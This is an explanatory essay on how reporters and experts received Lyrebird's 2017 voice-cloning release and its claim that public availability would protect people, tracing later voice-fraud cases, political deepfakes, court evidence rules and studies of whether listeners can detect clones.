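# How the press and experts received Lyrebird's voice-cloning release and its ethical case for it, 2017–2018

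## What did Lyrebird announce, and why did it say release would make people safer?

Lyrebird was a Montreal startup that developed voice-cloning software, which produces new speech that sounds like a particular person. On 24 April 2017 its founders announced that they could copy anyone's voice from one minute of audio, and they posted sample clips imitating Barack Obama, Donald Trump and Hillary Clinton. On a page about ethics, they conceded that such software could help people commit fraud or mislead diplomats. To reduce these risks, they proposed making the software available to everyone so that the public would learn how easily someone can fake a voice.

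### The founders and the announcement

*Lyrebird AI Learns to Copy Voices in 1 Minute* (Crowe, 2017) names Alexandre de Brébisson, Jose Sotelo and Kundan Kumar as the three founders. All were PhD students at MILA, a machine-learning lab at the University of Montreal. *Recreate Any Voice Using One Minute of Sample Audio*, a post on the chipmaker NVIDIA's developer site, lists their advisers as Aaron Courville and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning (the training of neural networks with many layers). Mila's student pages show that both men also supervised Sotelo's doctorate.

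Speech synthesis, the generation of spoken audio from text, was already in everyday use. Scientific American's *New AI Tech Can Mimic Any Voice* explained that assistants such as Siri and Alexa joined words and phrases from recordings of one speaker. Each new voice therefore required another large set of recordings. Lyrebird's founders offered to eliminate most of that work.

Lyrebird's main demonstration was a short scripted conversation, which NPR aired in *New Software Can Mimic Anyone's Voice*. The imitation Obama asks Trump whether he has heard of "this new technology", Trump asks whether he means the algorithm to copy voices, and Clinton joins in to say she thinks the makers used deep learning. In another clip, the imitation Trump says "I am not a robot. My intonation is always different" three times, with different intonation each time. The founders also said they could make a voice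 sound angry, sympathetic or stressed, and that the software could produce a thousand sentences in under half a second, according to The Verge's *Lyrebird claims it can recreate any voice using just one minute* (2017).

The public got only those clips in April. The founders promised an API, which would let other companies' programs use their software over the internet, and hoped to sell it to makers of audiobooks, video games, animated films and speech aids for people with disabilities. On the day of the announcement, The Next Web's *Eerie tech promises to copy anyone's voice from just 1 minute* (2017) reported the company's claim that the API was close to launching. NVIDIA, writing the same week, gave no timetable, and Lyrebird would not discuss prices with The Verge. A beta version did not come out until 7 September, according to the dates in *Lyrebird* (2017), a listing on the new-products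 site Product Hunt.

The clips drew plenty of interest all the same. De Brébisson told The Verge that more than 6,000 people had signed up for early access, and by later in the week Digital Trends had the number at 10,000. (The sign-ups measure how many people wanted to use the software or at least hear more about it. They are no guide to how many people had taken in the warning on the ethics page.)

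### How one minute could be enough

Lyrebird's network first learned from hours of speech by several speakers, then used a one-minute sample to adapt to a new voice. De Brébisson explained to Scientific American that "different voices share a lot of information." A minute of speech holds perhaps 150 words, far too few for a neural network to learn from scratch how written English turns into sound, so nearly all of the learning has to happen beforehand.

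The founders' research papers from before the launch do not describe the adapting step. A good public account of the general method came ten months later from a team at the Chinese company Baidu. Arık, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Neural Voice Cloning with a Few Samples*, split what their model learns into two parts. One is a large set of numbers, $W$, which every speaker shares and which governs how text becomes speech. The other is a short list of numbers for each speaker $s$, called the speaker embedding, $e_s$, which captures what is individual: pitch, speed, accent. In the first stage they adjusted both parts together, over all the training speakers, to make the generated audio match the real recordings as closely as possible:

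$$\min_{W,\,e}\ \mathbb{E}\big[L\big(f(t,s;W,e_s),\,a\big)\big]$$

Here $t$ is a text, $a$ is a real recording of speaker $s$ reading it, $f$ is the model's attempt at the same reading, and $L$ measures how far apart the two are. In the second stage a new person $k$ arrives with a few clips. The simplest way to clone that person is to leave the shared part as training left it (written $\widehat{W}$) and search only for a new embedding:

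$$\min_{e_k}\ \mathbb{E}\big[L\big(f(t,k;\widehat{W},e_k),\,a\big)\big]$$

This can work with so little audio because the embedding is far smaller than the full model. In their main experiments, Arık and colleagues used 820 hours of speech from 2,484 people for the first stage. The resulting model had about 25 million adjustable numbers, while the embedding had 128. A few clips are too little data to determine all the numbers in the model, but they can narrow down those in the embedding considerably.

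The Baidu team also tried two other ways to do the second stage. One adjusted the whole model to the new speaker, which took minutes, compared with about eight hours for the embedding-only search. With very few clips, though, the whole model tends to memorise the clips instead of learning the voice, so the team had to stop training early. The other used a separate network that produced an embedding from the clips in a few seconds. More clips improved the results of both adaptation and the separate-network approach. The same researchers estimated that training a single-speaker model from scratch requires about 20 hours of that speaker's audio.

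"One minute" and "hours of training data" therefore describe two stages of one process and do not conflict. In launch week, NVIDIA wrote that Lyrebird had trained its network on two speakers, a man and a woman, each reading ten hours of audiobooks, but its writer very probably mistook a laboratory test for the training of the product. *SampleRNN* (Mehri, Kumar and colleagues, 2016), the paper to which NVIDIA referred readers for details, did use two such readers, but to test the model's memory. The team, which included Sotelo and Bengio, let the model generate two seconds of sound, fed it one second of silence, let it continue, and checked whether it resumed in the same person's voice. It did so 83% of the time, compared with the 50% expected of a model with no memory of the first part. The experiment did not clone anyone's voice. The model did not take text as input, and the team described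 unconditional speech of this kind as sounding "at best" like mumbling.

A second paper, *Char2Wav* (Sotelo, Mehri and colleagues, 2017), is closer to what Lyrebird demonstrated. In its system, a "reader" turns text into a coarse description of the sound, and a version of SampleRNN turns that description into an audio waveform. Sotelo and colleagues trained the English version on recordings of 108 speakers. They provided samples but no systematic measurements, and they did not test the system on a speaker who was not in the training data.

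That left outside researchers with a claim and some clips. In July 2017, *VoiceLoop*, by Taigman, Wolf and colleagues at Facebook (2017), presented a system that fitted new voices by freezing a trained network and adjusting only the speaker embedding. The paper listed Char2Wav among recent work in the field but still called the imitation of new speakers from limited, uncontrolled recordings a "currently unrealized" promise of the emerging neural methods. This doesn't show that Lyrebird's claim was false, since the Facebook group was judging published work, which didn't include Lyrebird's cloning method. Baidu's later results make the claim quite plausible, but in April 2017 people had to take the one-minute figure largely on the founders' word.

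The one-minute figure is also best read as a minimum. De Brébisson told Scientific American that more data would "still definitely help". When the founders later made a talking video of Obama for a research project, *ObamaNet* (Kumar, Sotelo and colleagues, 2018), they used 17 hours of footage from 300 weekly presidential addresses and trained the voice on its audio. Neither Scientific American nor The Verge reported how much audio of each politician had gone into the April clips. All three politicians had been recorded for years, so the clips may have used more than a minute of audio each and don't by themselves show how good a one-minute clone was.

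### How convincing the clips were

Most of the people who wrote about Lyrebird's clips did not find them very convincing. Timo Baumann, a speech-processing researcher at Carnegie Mellon University who was not involved with the company, told Scientific American that he heard a buzzing noise and a faint robotic sheen. He said the clips also lacked the sounds of breathing and lip movement, which listeners pick up in ordinary conversation and which carry meaning. These flaws still made it possible to tell the clips from real speech, he said, and he thought a convincing copy in real time was a few years off. TechCrunch, a technology news site, described a metallic rasp. NPR's David Greene judged the voices "not good enough to fool anybody yet", and *Coming Soon*, a program from the San Francisco public broadcaster KQED, called them "robotic and disjointed", though a listener could most likely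 still tell which president was which.

The Next Web was more impressed and called the samples "pretty convincing". Reviewers also disagreed about which imitation was best. The Verge liked the Trump imitation and found the others noticeably more robotic, while eTeknix's *Lyrebird Algorithm Can Mimic Voices After Hearing Only 60 Seconds of Audio* ranked the Obama imitation first and the Clinton one last, and described the Trump one as bumpy in long sentences.

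All of these people knew they were listening to fakes, and most were listening for faults, which is easier than noticing a fake voice in a phone call they have no reason to doubt. Scientific American made the same point, writing that a clip might pass as genuine to "untrained ears and unsuspecting minds". None of the verdicts comes from a blind test in which listeners had to sort real recordings from synthetic ones, so they show that the clips had audible defects but not how many people the clips would have deceived.

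Reporters were struck more by how little audio the software needed than by how it sounded. They usually compared it with Project VoCo, a prototype Adobe had shown in November 2016 for editing speech much as Photoshop edits pictures. VoCo needed at least 20 minutes of a person's speech, while Lyrebird needed one. This comparison covers only the amount of audio and relies on each company's stated requirement. Still, the difference greatly affects who can become a target, because few private people have 20 minutes of clear speech online and many more have one.

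### The argument on the ethics page

Crowe quoted at length from the ethics statement, which is only a few paragraphs long. The founders began by boasting that Lyrebird was the first company able to reproduce a voice so accurately from so little audio. They said that this raised "important societal issues", and then argued for release.

Lyrebird's founders began by saying that societies, and particularly the courts of many countries, treat voice recordings as strong evidence. They wrote that their own technology "questions the validity of such evidence" because it makes audio easy to manipulate. They warned that this could lead to "misleading diplomats, fraud", and any other problem that comes from stealing someone's identity. This was candid for a company introducing a product, and reporters who later listed possible harms could start from the founders' own list.

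The founders wrote that they wanted "to ensure that there will be no such risks" by making the technology publicly available to anyone. They hoped everyone would soon know that voices can be copied. On this reasoning, public release reduces harm because people learn that recordings can be fake. They also said they wanted to draw attention to how little audio recordings might prove in the near future.

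The statement does not explain how release would make people safer. The founders explained some of the reasoning in interviews, each time by analogy with photo editing. De Brébisson told The Verge that the situation was comparable to Photoshop, since people now know that photos can be faked. Sotelo told KQED that someone who sees a picture of him standing on the moon will probably assume it is fake, because they know that image-editing software exists. On this view, fakes do harm when people don't know they are possible, and people learn that they are possible when the tool is in general use.

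The Photoshop analogy also suggests why people might need access to the tool and not just news of it. In April 2017 the public was already learning from a demonstration and a week of headlines that voice cloning existed, with no product on offer. If the comparison holds, wide use adds something that headlines don't, because people have seen doctored pictures all their lives and many have made one. This argument is reasonable, but the founders did not spell it out on the page, and they cited no evidence for it.

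The remedy would also affect two of the harms on the founders' list differently. A diplomat who knows about voice cloning may be harder to fool with a fake call, but the doubt about recordings that the founders hoped to spread would also weaken recordings as evidence. They seem to have accepted this drawback. Sotelo told KQED that a world in which people can no longer trust audio was "not a really comforting solution", but that the founders believed it was "basically the only solution available". He also claimed less for release than the founders had on the ethics page, where they wrote of ensuring that there would be no such risks. He told KQED that making the technology public could "mitigate the problems".

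## What harms did reporters and experts foresee, and which came about?

Lyrebird's ethics page had listed fraud, misled diplomats and weakened court evidence as possible harms. In the weeks after the launch, reporters and specialists gave specific examples, such as a fake president announcing a war or a phone call from a fake relative. Some predicted that such things would happen, while others said only that they "could", a claim that is unlikely to be proved wrong.

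### Impersonation by phone

Most of the launch coverage was about forged recordings. Bruce Schneier, a security technologist who lectures at Harvard's Kennedy School, was more worried about live impersonation. In *Forging Voice* (2017), a post on his blog Schneier on Security, he wrote that "the larger security risk will be real-time forgery" and asked readers to imagine an attacker on the telephone who sounded like someone the victim knew. He thought people were unprepared for this because they use voices to authenticate each other all the time.

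Schneier did not explain why a live call would be worse, but some reasons are easy to see. Someone who receives a suspicious recording can replay it, compare it with real speech or send it to an expert, while someone on the phone has a few minutes at most and usually has nothing to examine afterwards. The phone line also strips out some of the voice's detail, and the caller can answer questions and press for a quick decision. Banks that identify customers by voice at least use software designed to do so, whereas relatives and colleagues do it by ear and hardly notice that they are doing it.

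Schneier described Lyrebird as needing "a large amount of sample inputs", although its founders advertised that it needed only one minute of audio. His argument therefore did not depend on their claim.

One reader, commenting on the post as "Slime Mold with Mustard", expected less harm. The reader wrote that a clone might fool a victim who did not know the speaker well during a brief call, but that doing more would require software that also captured the speaker's choice of words.

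Thirteen months later, a journalist phoned his mother using a clone of his voice, and she believed she was talking to him. Bloomberg's *This AI Can Clone Any Voice, Including Yours* (2018), a film first broadcast on 5 June, follows Ashlee Vance to Montreal to meet Lyrebird's founders. Bloomberg's published description of the film does not mention the call, but Marketing AI Institute's *How To Create a Digital Clone of Your Voice in Seconds* recounts it. Vance read a few sentences aloud, the system took about a minute to build his digital voice, and he could then type whatever he wanted it to say. When he told his mother that she had been talking to a machine, she answered, "I thought I was talking to you, that's crazy!"

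This was one call to one person, and a mother who hears her son on the phone has no particular reason to doubt him. But Schneier had exactly that situation in mind, and the reviewers of the April 2017 clips could not test it.

How much the call proves about live forgery depends on whether Vance typed his replies while his mother was talking or prepared them beforehand, which Marketing AI Institute does not say. Typing them live would make the call a slow but real case of what Schneier feared, while preparing them would make it closer to playing a recording down the phone. Vance had also cloned his own voice. The Next Web (2018) found in January that users of Lyrebird's public app had to read out sentences shown on screen, so the call does not show that a stranger could have used the app to copy him.

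According to The Verge's report on a deepfake voice scam, the first reported case of criminals making such a call dates from 2019, when the chief executive of a UK energy firm sent €220,000 to a Hungarian supplier after a call that seemed to come from the head of the parent company. Bradley's *Audio Deepfakes* (2024), an article from a law firm, describes a larger loss in 2020, when the manager of a Japanese company's Hong Kong branch authorised $35 million in transfers after a call he believed was from the parent company's director.

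Both cases closely fit Schneier's description and Timo Baumann's 2017 estimate that convincing real-time copies were a few years away. Neither is evidence against Lyrebird, since nobody has publicly identified the software the callers used. The callers also may not have needed a tool that worked from one minute of audio. The Verge pointed out that recordings of a senior executive's voice are often plentiful in earnings calls, interviews and speeches.

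### What the fraud figures can show

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, which collects reports of online crime from the public, counted complaints involving AI separately for the first time in its report on 2025. PPC Land's *AI-linked fraud costs Americans $893 million, FBI reports for 2025* lists 22,364 such complaints and $893 million in losses, out of $20.9 billion for all crimes reported to the centre. Most of the $893 million had little to do with phone calls from fake relatives or bosses.

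| Type of fraud | AI-linked losses, 2025 | Where synthetic voices come in |
|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | $632 million | Clips of celebrities and executives endorsing a scheme, alongside text written by chatbots |
| Business email compromise | $30 million | Calls in a boss's voice that back up a fraudulent email |
| Employment fraud | almost $13 million | Disguised voices in online job interviews |
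| Distress scams | more than $5 million | Calls in the voice of a relative who claims to be in trouble |

Distress scams come nearest to Schneier's example, and they make up less than 1% of the AI-linked losses. Adding every AI-linked case of business email compromise, including any that used only written text, brings the share to about 4%. Investment fraud accounts for 71%, and its synthetic voices appear largely in material that the criminals prepared in advance. So Schneier was right that criminals would impersonate people by phone, but the reported losses do not support his view that live forgery would be the larger risk. (He may have been thinking of more than money, of course.)

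These figures also leave out victims who never suspected a clone, because the FBI's analysts counted a complaint as AI-related only if the person filing it mentioned AI. It is hard to tell which kind of fraud this undercounts more. A parent who wires bail money will probably soon speak to the real child and learn that the voice was fake, while an investor may never learn that a celebrity's endorsement was synthetic. But the parent may assume that a person imitated the child over a bad line, and report the theft without mentioning AI.

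People reported losing $3.5 billion to imposter scams in 2025, and reported losses had nearly tripled since 2020, according to the Federal Trade Commission (2026), the main US consumer-protection agency. Voice cloning can assist these scams, but the total doesn't measure how much it was used, because imposters can also send text messages or lie in their own voices.

The FBI's account of business fraud shows more clearly how the harm works. SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026) explains that criminals first send an email in which an executive appears to order a transfer, then confirm the order in a follow-up call using a cloned voice. An employee who doubts the email would naturally be reassured by hearing the boss's voice, so the cloned call makes the false order more convincing.

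Reporters in 2017 also worried about voice authentication. The Verge wrote that synthetic voices could already trick identity-checking software, and Scientific American said the new technology might undermine such systems. Seven years later, OpenAI urged financial institutions to phase out voice-based authentication when it described Voice Engine, which copied a voice from a 15-second recording, according to Nover in *That robot sounds just like you*. Bradley describes criminals who combine a cloned voice with leaked personal information to persuade customer-service workers that they are speaking to a client.

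Live forgery has also become easier since Vance had to type his lines. Progreso Weekly's *Marco Rubio impersonator contacted officials using AI voice deepfakes*, written by cybersecurity researchers, explains that a chatbot can now write replies in real time for a cloned voice to speak. Software can therefore carry on a whole phone conversation. This partly supplies what Schneier's commenter thought was missing, although a chatbot would still need examples of a person's speech or writing to imitate their choice of words.

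### Fake statements by politicians

The Verge raised the most dramatic possibility of launch week, a Facebook video of Donald Trump announcing that the US was bombing North Korea, "going viral before you know it". It suggested that such a video could combine a realistic voice with 2016 research that let engineers control politicians' faces in video like puppets. KQED raised a similar possibility, asking listeners to imagine Orson Welles's 1938 radio drama *The War of the Worlds* with the voices of presidents and a war between countries.

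Natasha Lomas (2017), in *Lyrebird is a voice mimic for the fake news era*, came closer to a prediction. She wrote in TechCrunch that fake news would get worse once anyone could easily generate a "recording" of a person apparently incriminating themselves. Such a fake would require only a damaging sentence in a recognisable voice, without video, and could target people other than presidents.

Greg Allen made the broadest forecast in an opinion essay for Wired, *Artificial Intelligence Will Make Forging Anything Entirely Too Easy*. He thought even untrained listeners could easily tell that a computer had made Lyrebird's clips, but he worried about how fast the technology was improving. Under the headline was a warning that "the world of truth" was about to be upended.

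Something very like The Verge's scenario appeared within six years. According to Fortune's *Artificial intelligence makes voice cloning easy* (2023), someone used a publicly available cloning tool to alter a video so that Joe Biden seemed to say the US was launching a nuclear attack on Russia. The video was on YouTube, but no international crisis followed. Journalists and governments can check a false announcement of war very quickly. The Verge was right that people would be able to make such a fake, but it had not said what would happen once one went viral.

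In January 2024 thousands of people in New Hampshire received an automated call in which a fake Biden voice urged them not to vote in the state's Democratic primary. "Your vote makes a difference in November, not this Tuesday," the voice said, according to Michigan Public (2024). An ally of Dean Phillips, who was running against Biden for the nomination, paid for the call. Nover reports that the person who made the audio said it cost $150.

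The Biden audio deepfake is one of the few cases with good evidence of which tool was used. Pindrop, a company that detects voice fraud, analysed the audio and concluded that its maker had used technology from ElevenLabs, a voice-cloning company with no part in Lyrebird's 2017 release. ElevenLabs then suspended the user responsible, according to a person familiar with the matter (Murphy, Metz and Bergen, 2024, *AI firm ElevenLabs bans account for Biden audio deepfake*).

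Within weeks, New Hampshire's attorney general had named a Texas telemarketing company as the source of the calls and opened an investigation into illegal voter suppression. On 8 February, the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates US telephone services, ruled that robocalls with AI-generated voices were illegal under existing telecoms law. In March, New Hampshire's legislature passed a law requiring political advertisements to disclose their use of AI.

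The low price supports Lomas's prediction that such fakes would become trivially easy to make. Nobody has established how many people stayed at home because of the call. It sent a fixed message to thousands of people, whereas the attacker Schneier described would talk to one victim and adapt to the answers.

A fake recording from 2025, in which US Vice President JD Vance (no relation to the Bloomberg journalist) seemed to disparage Elon Musk, matches Lomas's own scenario well. 404 Media's *Viral Audio of JD Vance Badmouthing Elon Musk Is Fake* reported that users had reposted it dozens of times on TikTok, as well as on YouTube and X. The voice sounded exactly like Vance's, and the static resembled that of genuine leaked recordings of politicians. Reality Defender, which detects synthetic media, noted that the static also made the fake harder for automatic detectors to recognise. Such noise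 can hide the flaws by which reviewers recognised Lyrebird's clips in 2017, and listeners expect a secret recording to sound bad.

The founders' list of possible harms included misled diplomats, and even that now has a near equivalent. In 2025, according to Progreso Weekly, an impostor contacted officials using an AI-generated copy of the voice of Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state. The match is not exact, because contacting officials is not the same as deceiving them.

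### Recordings in court

When reporters wrote about the risk to court evidence, they drew largely on Lyrebird's ethics page. MIT Technology Review's *Real or Fake?* quoted the founders' sentence about it without adding a lawyer's or judge's opinion. Scientific American went a little further, raising the concern that such software could make voice and video recordings unusable as evidence. The firmest prediction came from Lyrebird's de Brébisson, who told The Verge that he thought audio recordings were "going to become less and less reliable".

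Baumann, who was calmer about this, told Scientific American that people would probably still be able to detect tampered audio, "but I'm not saying that everybody will check." He was less worried about perfect fakes than about courts and newsrooms failing to check recordings.

A US court first checks a recording under Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which requires the party offering it to present enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that it is what the party says it is. The judge decides only whether the evidence meets that fairly low bar, and the jury then decides whether to believe the recording. The party can have someone who took part in the conversation testify that the recording is accurate, show who has held the file since it was made, or call an expert to look for signs of editing.

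The rule also allows an easier route, in which a witness who has heard a person speak identifies that person's voice on a recording. This relies on an everyday skill that Schneier thought people trusted too much. Ashlee Vance's mother could have sworn in good faith that the cloned voice she heard on the phone in 2018 was her son's.

The committee of judges and lawyers that proposes changes to the federal evidence rules has drafted a stricter test for suspected AI fakes. It has two steps:

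1. The party objecting to a recording must present evidence from which a jury could find that AI fabricated it. A bare accusation is not enough.
2. The party offering the recording must then persuade the judge that it is more likely than not genuine, a higher bar than Rule 901 now sets.

In 2025 the committee kept this draft in reserve instead of publishing it for comment. It did publish another proposal, Rule 707, but that covers the reliability of machine-generated analysis that a party offers without an expert witness, and would not help a judge who suspects a forgery. On the usual timetable for federal rules, neither text could take effect before December 2027, so federal judges are still handling cloned voices with the test they had when Lyrebird launched.

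Fakes have nevertheless reached the courts. In September 2025 Victoria Kolakowski, a California judge, threw out a housing dispute, *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield*, after finding that the plaintiffs had submitted a deepfaked video of a witness. The fake was crude and the judge noticed it, so the case supports Baumann's belief that courts could still detect tampering, but it is weak evidence of how often better fakes go undetected. Carpenter and Amadeus (2025) said in *The FAIK Files 3.14.25*, a podcast about AI and deception, that people in court find it hard even to raise the possibility of an AI voice. If that is common, fakes that nobody formally challenges may be a bigger problem than fakes that experts cannot detect.

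Courts still admit recordings, so the fear that they would become unusable has not come true. De Brébisson's milder forecast has been more accurate, because a familiar voice on a recording is weaker proof of who spoke than it was in 2017.

### Trusting a voice too much

Baumann also had a worry unrelated to forgery, which got much less attention. He told Scientific American that people might trust a device with a humanlike voice too much. They might give it personal information or accept its advice about what to buy, treating it as a friend when it was a product that served a company's interests. "Compared to text, voice is just much more natural and intimate to us," he said.

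Telling people that voices can be faked would do little to reduce this risk, because the user already knows the speaker is a machine. The risk comes from users responding to a warm voice as they would to a person, and a company can benefit from that response without breaking any law or copying anyone's voice.

The blog Schneier on Security later took up both halves of the argument. *AIs and Robots Should Sound Robotic* (2025) noted that new synthetic voices could mimic every nuance of human speech, down to regional accents, and proposed that machines use robotic voices instead. *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* (2026) considered advertising inside AI conversations and argued that a system able to discuss a person's particular concerns could influence spending and even beliefs more subtly than search advertising does. It dealt with AI dialogue in general, so it supports Baumann's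 point about purchasing advice more than his point about voice. Like Baumann in 2017, it described what such systems could do to people and did not measure what they had done.

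## Does knowing that voices can be faked protect people?

The founders' argument that release would protect people by making them aware of fakes (the awareness rationale) needs four claims to hold:

1. Releasing the software teaches the public that anyone's voice can be copied.
2. People who know this become more sceptical of the voices they hear.
3. Their scepticism stops fakes from working.
4. The harm this prevents is greater than the harm from putting the tool in more hands.

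In 2017, critics attacked several of these claims, usually in a sentence or two. Most of the evidence came years later, and much of it concerns video rather than audio.

### The Photoshop comparison

The founders' strongest argument was their comparison with Photoshop, including Sotelo's example of a picture of himself on the moon. The comparison is somewhat persuasive because the public did get used to a cheap tool for faking evidence. Schneier told Scientific American that there was no way at the time to stop people from using the technology for fraudulent audio, and that the risk of hearing a fake clip was "the new reality". If nobody can prevent the fakes, Sotelo's view that public awareness was the only solution is easier to understand.

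But the moon picture is an easy case, because anyone who knows that Sotelo is a graduate student in Montreal would doubt it even without having heard of Photoshop. A fraudster chooses something believable, such as a son who has crashed the car or a boss who wants an invoice paid today. De Brébisson conceded much of this when he told The Verge that people still fall for convincing doctored photos in the right context. That counts against the third claim, because someone can know that fakes exist and still not suspect the one in front of them. The Verge wrote in *Lyrebird claims it can recreate any voice using just one minute* that the founders' fix "feels far from adequate".

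Deirdre Mulligan, a director of UC Berkeley's Center for Law and Technology, told KQED that people treat transparency as "some magic pixie dust". They assume that if a company is open about what it is doing, the public will become knowledgeable and then protect itself. "What kind of self-help are you going to do?" she asked. Her objection applies even if the founders' first two claims are true, because a listener who has learned about cloning and become suspicious still needs a way to act on the suspicion. Some people won't act even when they have a way, since, as Baumann remarked, not everybody would check a recording.

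The first claim has a different weakness, because Lyrebird's clips were already teaching the public about cloning before anyone could use the software. In 2018 the comedian Jordan Peele and BuzzFeed also taught by demonstration, making a fake video of Obama to warn Americans about the danger of faked video. It had over 8.4 million views on YouTube (Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow, 2022, *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes*). Release therefore deserves credit only for what it teaches beyond a good demonstration, while almost all the harm from wider access comes from release.

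### The liar's dividend

These critics doubted that knowing voices can be faked would do much good. Two American law professors, Chesney and Citron (2018), argued in *Deep Fakes* that it could also do harm. They posted the paper in July 2018, and the version published in 2019 mentions Lyrebird's clips as an example of the new audio fakes.

Suppose an official is recorded asking for a bribe. If nobody has heard of voice cloning, the official will struggle to explain the recording away. Once most people have heard of voice cloning, the official can call the recording a fake, and some will believe the claim or at least become unsure. Chesney and Citron called this advantage the liar's dividend. In the published version of *Deep Fakes*, they wrote that it "flows, perversely, in proportion to success in educating the public". On that view, the better Lyrebird's plan worked, the more it would help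 people who had been recorded doing something wrong.

One reader welcomed the same possibility. In a comment on Chen's blog post *Lyrebird.ai is a new site that will allow anyone*, the reader suggested that cloning might be good for privacy because anyone could now say "Someone must have used Lyrebird!"

People were already dismissing real recordings as fake before Lyrebird launched, though. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) cites Jim Fouts, an American mayor who in early 2017 called recordings of himself insulting women and Black people "phony, engineered tapes", although experts had confirmed them. Awareness of cloning changes how plausible such a denial sounds.

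This example uses invented numbers to compare the possible benefits and harms of a general warning. Suppose people hear 1,000 clips, of which 10 are fake, and believe 90% of the real ones and 90% of the fake ones. A warning then makes them more suspicious of every clip, and they believe only 70% of each kind.

| | Before the warning | After the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Fake clips believed, out of 10 | 9 | 7 |
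| Genuine clips doubted, out of 990 | 99 | 297 |

The warning stops two fakes and casts doubt on 198 more genuine clips, or 99 for each fake stopped. More generally, if a share $p$ of the clips is fake and the warning lowers belief in all clips equally, each fake stopped costs

$$\frac{1-p}{p}$$

genuine clips doubted. The size of the drop in belief cancels out, so a stronger warning of the same kind gives no better rate of exchange.

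The warning may still be worth giving, because believing a fake could easily be more than 99 times as bad as doubting a genuine clip, for instance when the fake would cost someone their savings and the doubt would only lead them to make a second phone call. The share of fakes also depends on which clips people become suspicious of. Among urgent calls asking for money by wire transfer, it might be half, and then people would wrongly doubt only one genuine call for each fake they stopped.

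The same numbers can illustrate the founders' fourth claim. If releasing the tool also raises the number of fakes from 10 to 13, listeners who believe 70% of them still fall for about nine, as many as before anyone warned them. The founders did not estimate either effect.

### Whether listeners can hear a clone

Awareness might help by making people listen more carefully. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2024) tested how well careful listening works with audio alone. They cloned the voices of 220 people with ElevenLabs' commercial service, giving it two recorded responses from each speaker.

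In the first experiment, 304 listeners heard pairs of clips and judged whether the same person was speaking in both. The researchers did not tell them that some voices might be synthetic. Listeners judged a clone and its original to be the same person about 80% of the time, while the typical listener judged only 11% of pairs of different people with similar voices to be the same person. In the second experiment, 300 other listeners heard single clips and judged whether each was real or AI-generated. They correctly identified 60.8% of the clones and 67.4% of the real voices.

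The second group knew more than Lyrebird had hoped to teach the public. They knew that fakes existed, that they were about to hear some, and what a few examples sounded like, and listening was their only task. They still took about four in ten clones for real people and about a third of real people for fakes. Barrington and colleagues expect people to do worse in ordinary life, where their attention is elsewhere. But the speakers were strangers, and the clips lasted about five seconds on average. Listeners did somewhat better with longer clips, and someone who gets a call from a supposed relative has more to go on than someone judging a single sentence from a stranger.

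People who use a cloning tool may learn something they wouldn't learn from a headline, because they hear voices they know are synthetic. Mai, Bray and colleagues (2023) come close to testing this in *Warning*. Before the test, they played five speech clips labelled as fake to about half of their 529 participants, which improved results only slightly. Overall, participants who judged one clip at a time correctly identified 73% of the fakes and 68% of the real speech.

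Practice with feedback may help more. Müller and Choong (2026), in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, ran an online game in which 1,768 players judged audio clips and learned after each one whether they had been right. Players were correct 67% of the time in their first five rounds, and those who had played more than 15 rounds were correct 71% of the time. Part of that gain may come from worse players giving up earlier.

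The same study provides the best available comparison over time, because an earlier version of the game ran in 2021. Players' accuracy on fakes fell only slightly, from 72.9% to 71.2%, but their accuracy on real speech fell from 72.7% to 64.1%. Müller and Choong call this a "skepticism shift" and conclude that people increasingly distrust authentic recordings. If they are right, something like Lyrebird's second claim has come true, along with the side effect that Chesney and Citron feared.

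The figures better support a weaker conclusion, that suspicion rose only slightly. On an even mix of real and fake clips, these rates imply that players answered "fake" about 50% of the time in 2021 and 54% in 2026. The 2026 players were also worse at telling real clips from fake ones, probably because the newer fakes were better. Fakes from commercial services were the hardest to detect, and players caught only 61.3% of them. The 2026 game also drew some of its real clips from collections that did not exist in 2021, and its players had chosen to take part, so the two groups of listeners may differ.

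AI voices may be even harder to detect in scam calls. For *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues had human speakers and AI voices read the same short scripts about bank fraud, unpaid tax and prizes, complete with "uh" and "um". Listeners were right 37.5% of the time, which is worse than guessing. The exact figure means little with only 22 listeners and 16 clips, and the AI voices were stock voices, not clones of people the listeners knew. The listeners' reasons are still informative, because they relied on pauses, filler words and emotion as signs of a human speaker, and the synthetic voices had these too.

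### What a general warning does

Ternovski and colleagues came closest to testing Lyrebird's message, though with video. They warned people that computers could now convincingly manipulate videos to make someone appear to say things they had never said, without saying that any particular video was fake. Lyrebird's founders hoped everyone would soon know very nearly the same thing about voices.

The first of their two experiments, with 1,396 Americans, used an actor playing a politician who wanted doctors to try essential oils on cancer patients before conventional medicine. Some participants saw the real recording and others saw a deepfake of it, with or without the warning above it. They then rated, on a seven-point scale, how strongly they agreed that the video was fake. The warning raised the rating by 0.5 points for the deepfake and 0.73 for the real video. The difference between these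 increases was not statistically significant, so the warning did not help people tell real from fake. The invented example above assumes the same pattern, in which suspicion rises for everything.

The second experiment used a genuine clip of the Republican politician Mitt Romney promising in 2002 to protect a woman's right to choose an abortion. Among 1,925 people who knew his party, the warning raised the share who thought the clip was fake from 24.2% to 34.6%. It also made them 14 percentage points less likely to say, correctly, that he had once supported access to abortion.

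These effects may be larger than those of ordinary awareness, because participants read the warning immediately before watching. Someone who read about Lyrebird in 2017 and gets a strange phone call a year later may not think of it. They would then doubt fewer genuine recordings, but would also be less protected against fake ones.

A more recent video experiment offers some support for the founders' case. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, showed people a fictional official admitting to a bribe and asked them to rate his guilt from −3 to +3. A general reminder that deepfakes exist lowered the average rating from 2.14 to 0.73 for the fake video and from 2.18 to 1.49 for the real one, a drop about half as large. However, each group had only about 40 people, so the difference between the two drops could be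 due to chance.

Their other result is worse for the third claim. Some viewers read a warning that the video they were about to see was a deepfake, and still gave the official an average guilt rating of 0.62. A control group, who couldn't hear the confession over the noise of a slot machine, gave an average of −0.29. Even people who said they believed the warning relied on the video. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that participants may have been playing along with a fictional story. If the effect is real, it matters more for smears than for fraud, because someone who realises that a caller is a machine will probably keep their money, but a recording that everyone knows is fake may still damage a politician's reputation.

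### Whether liars profit

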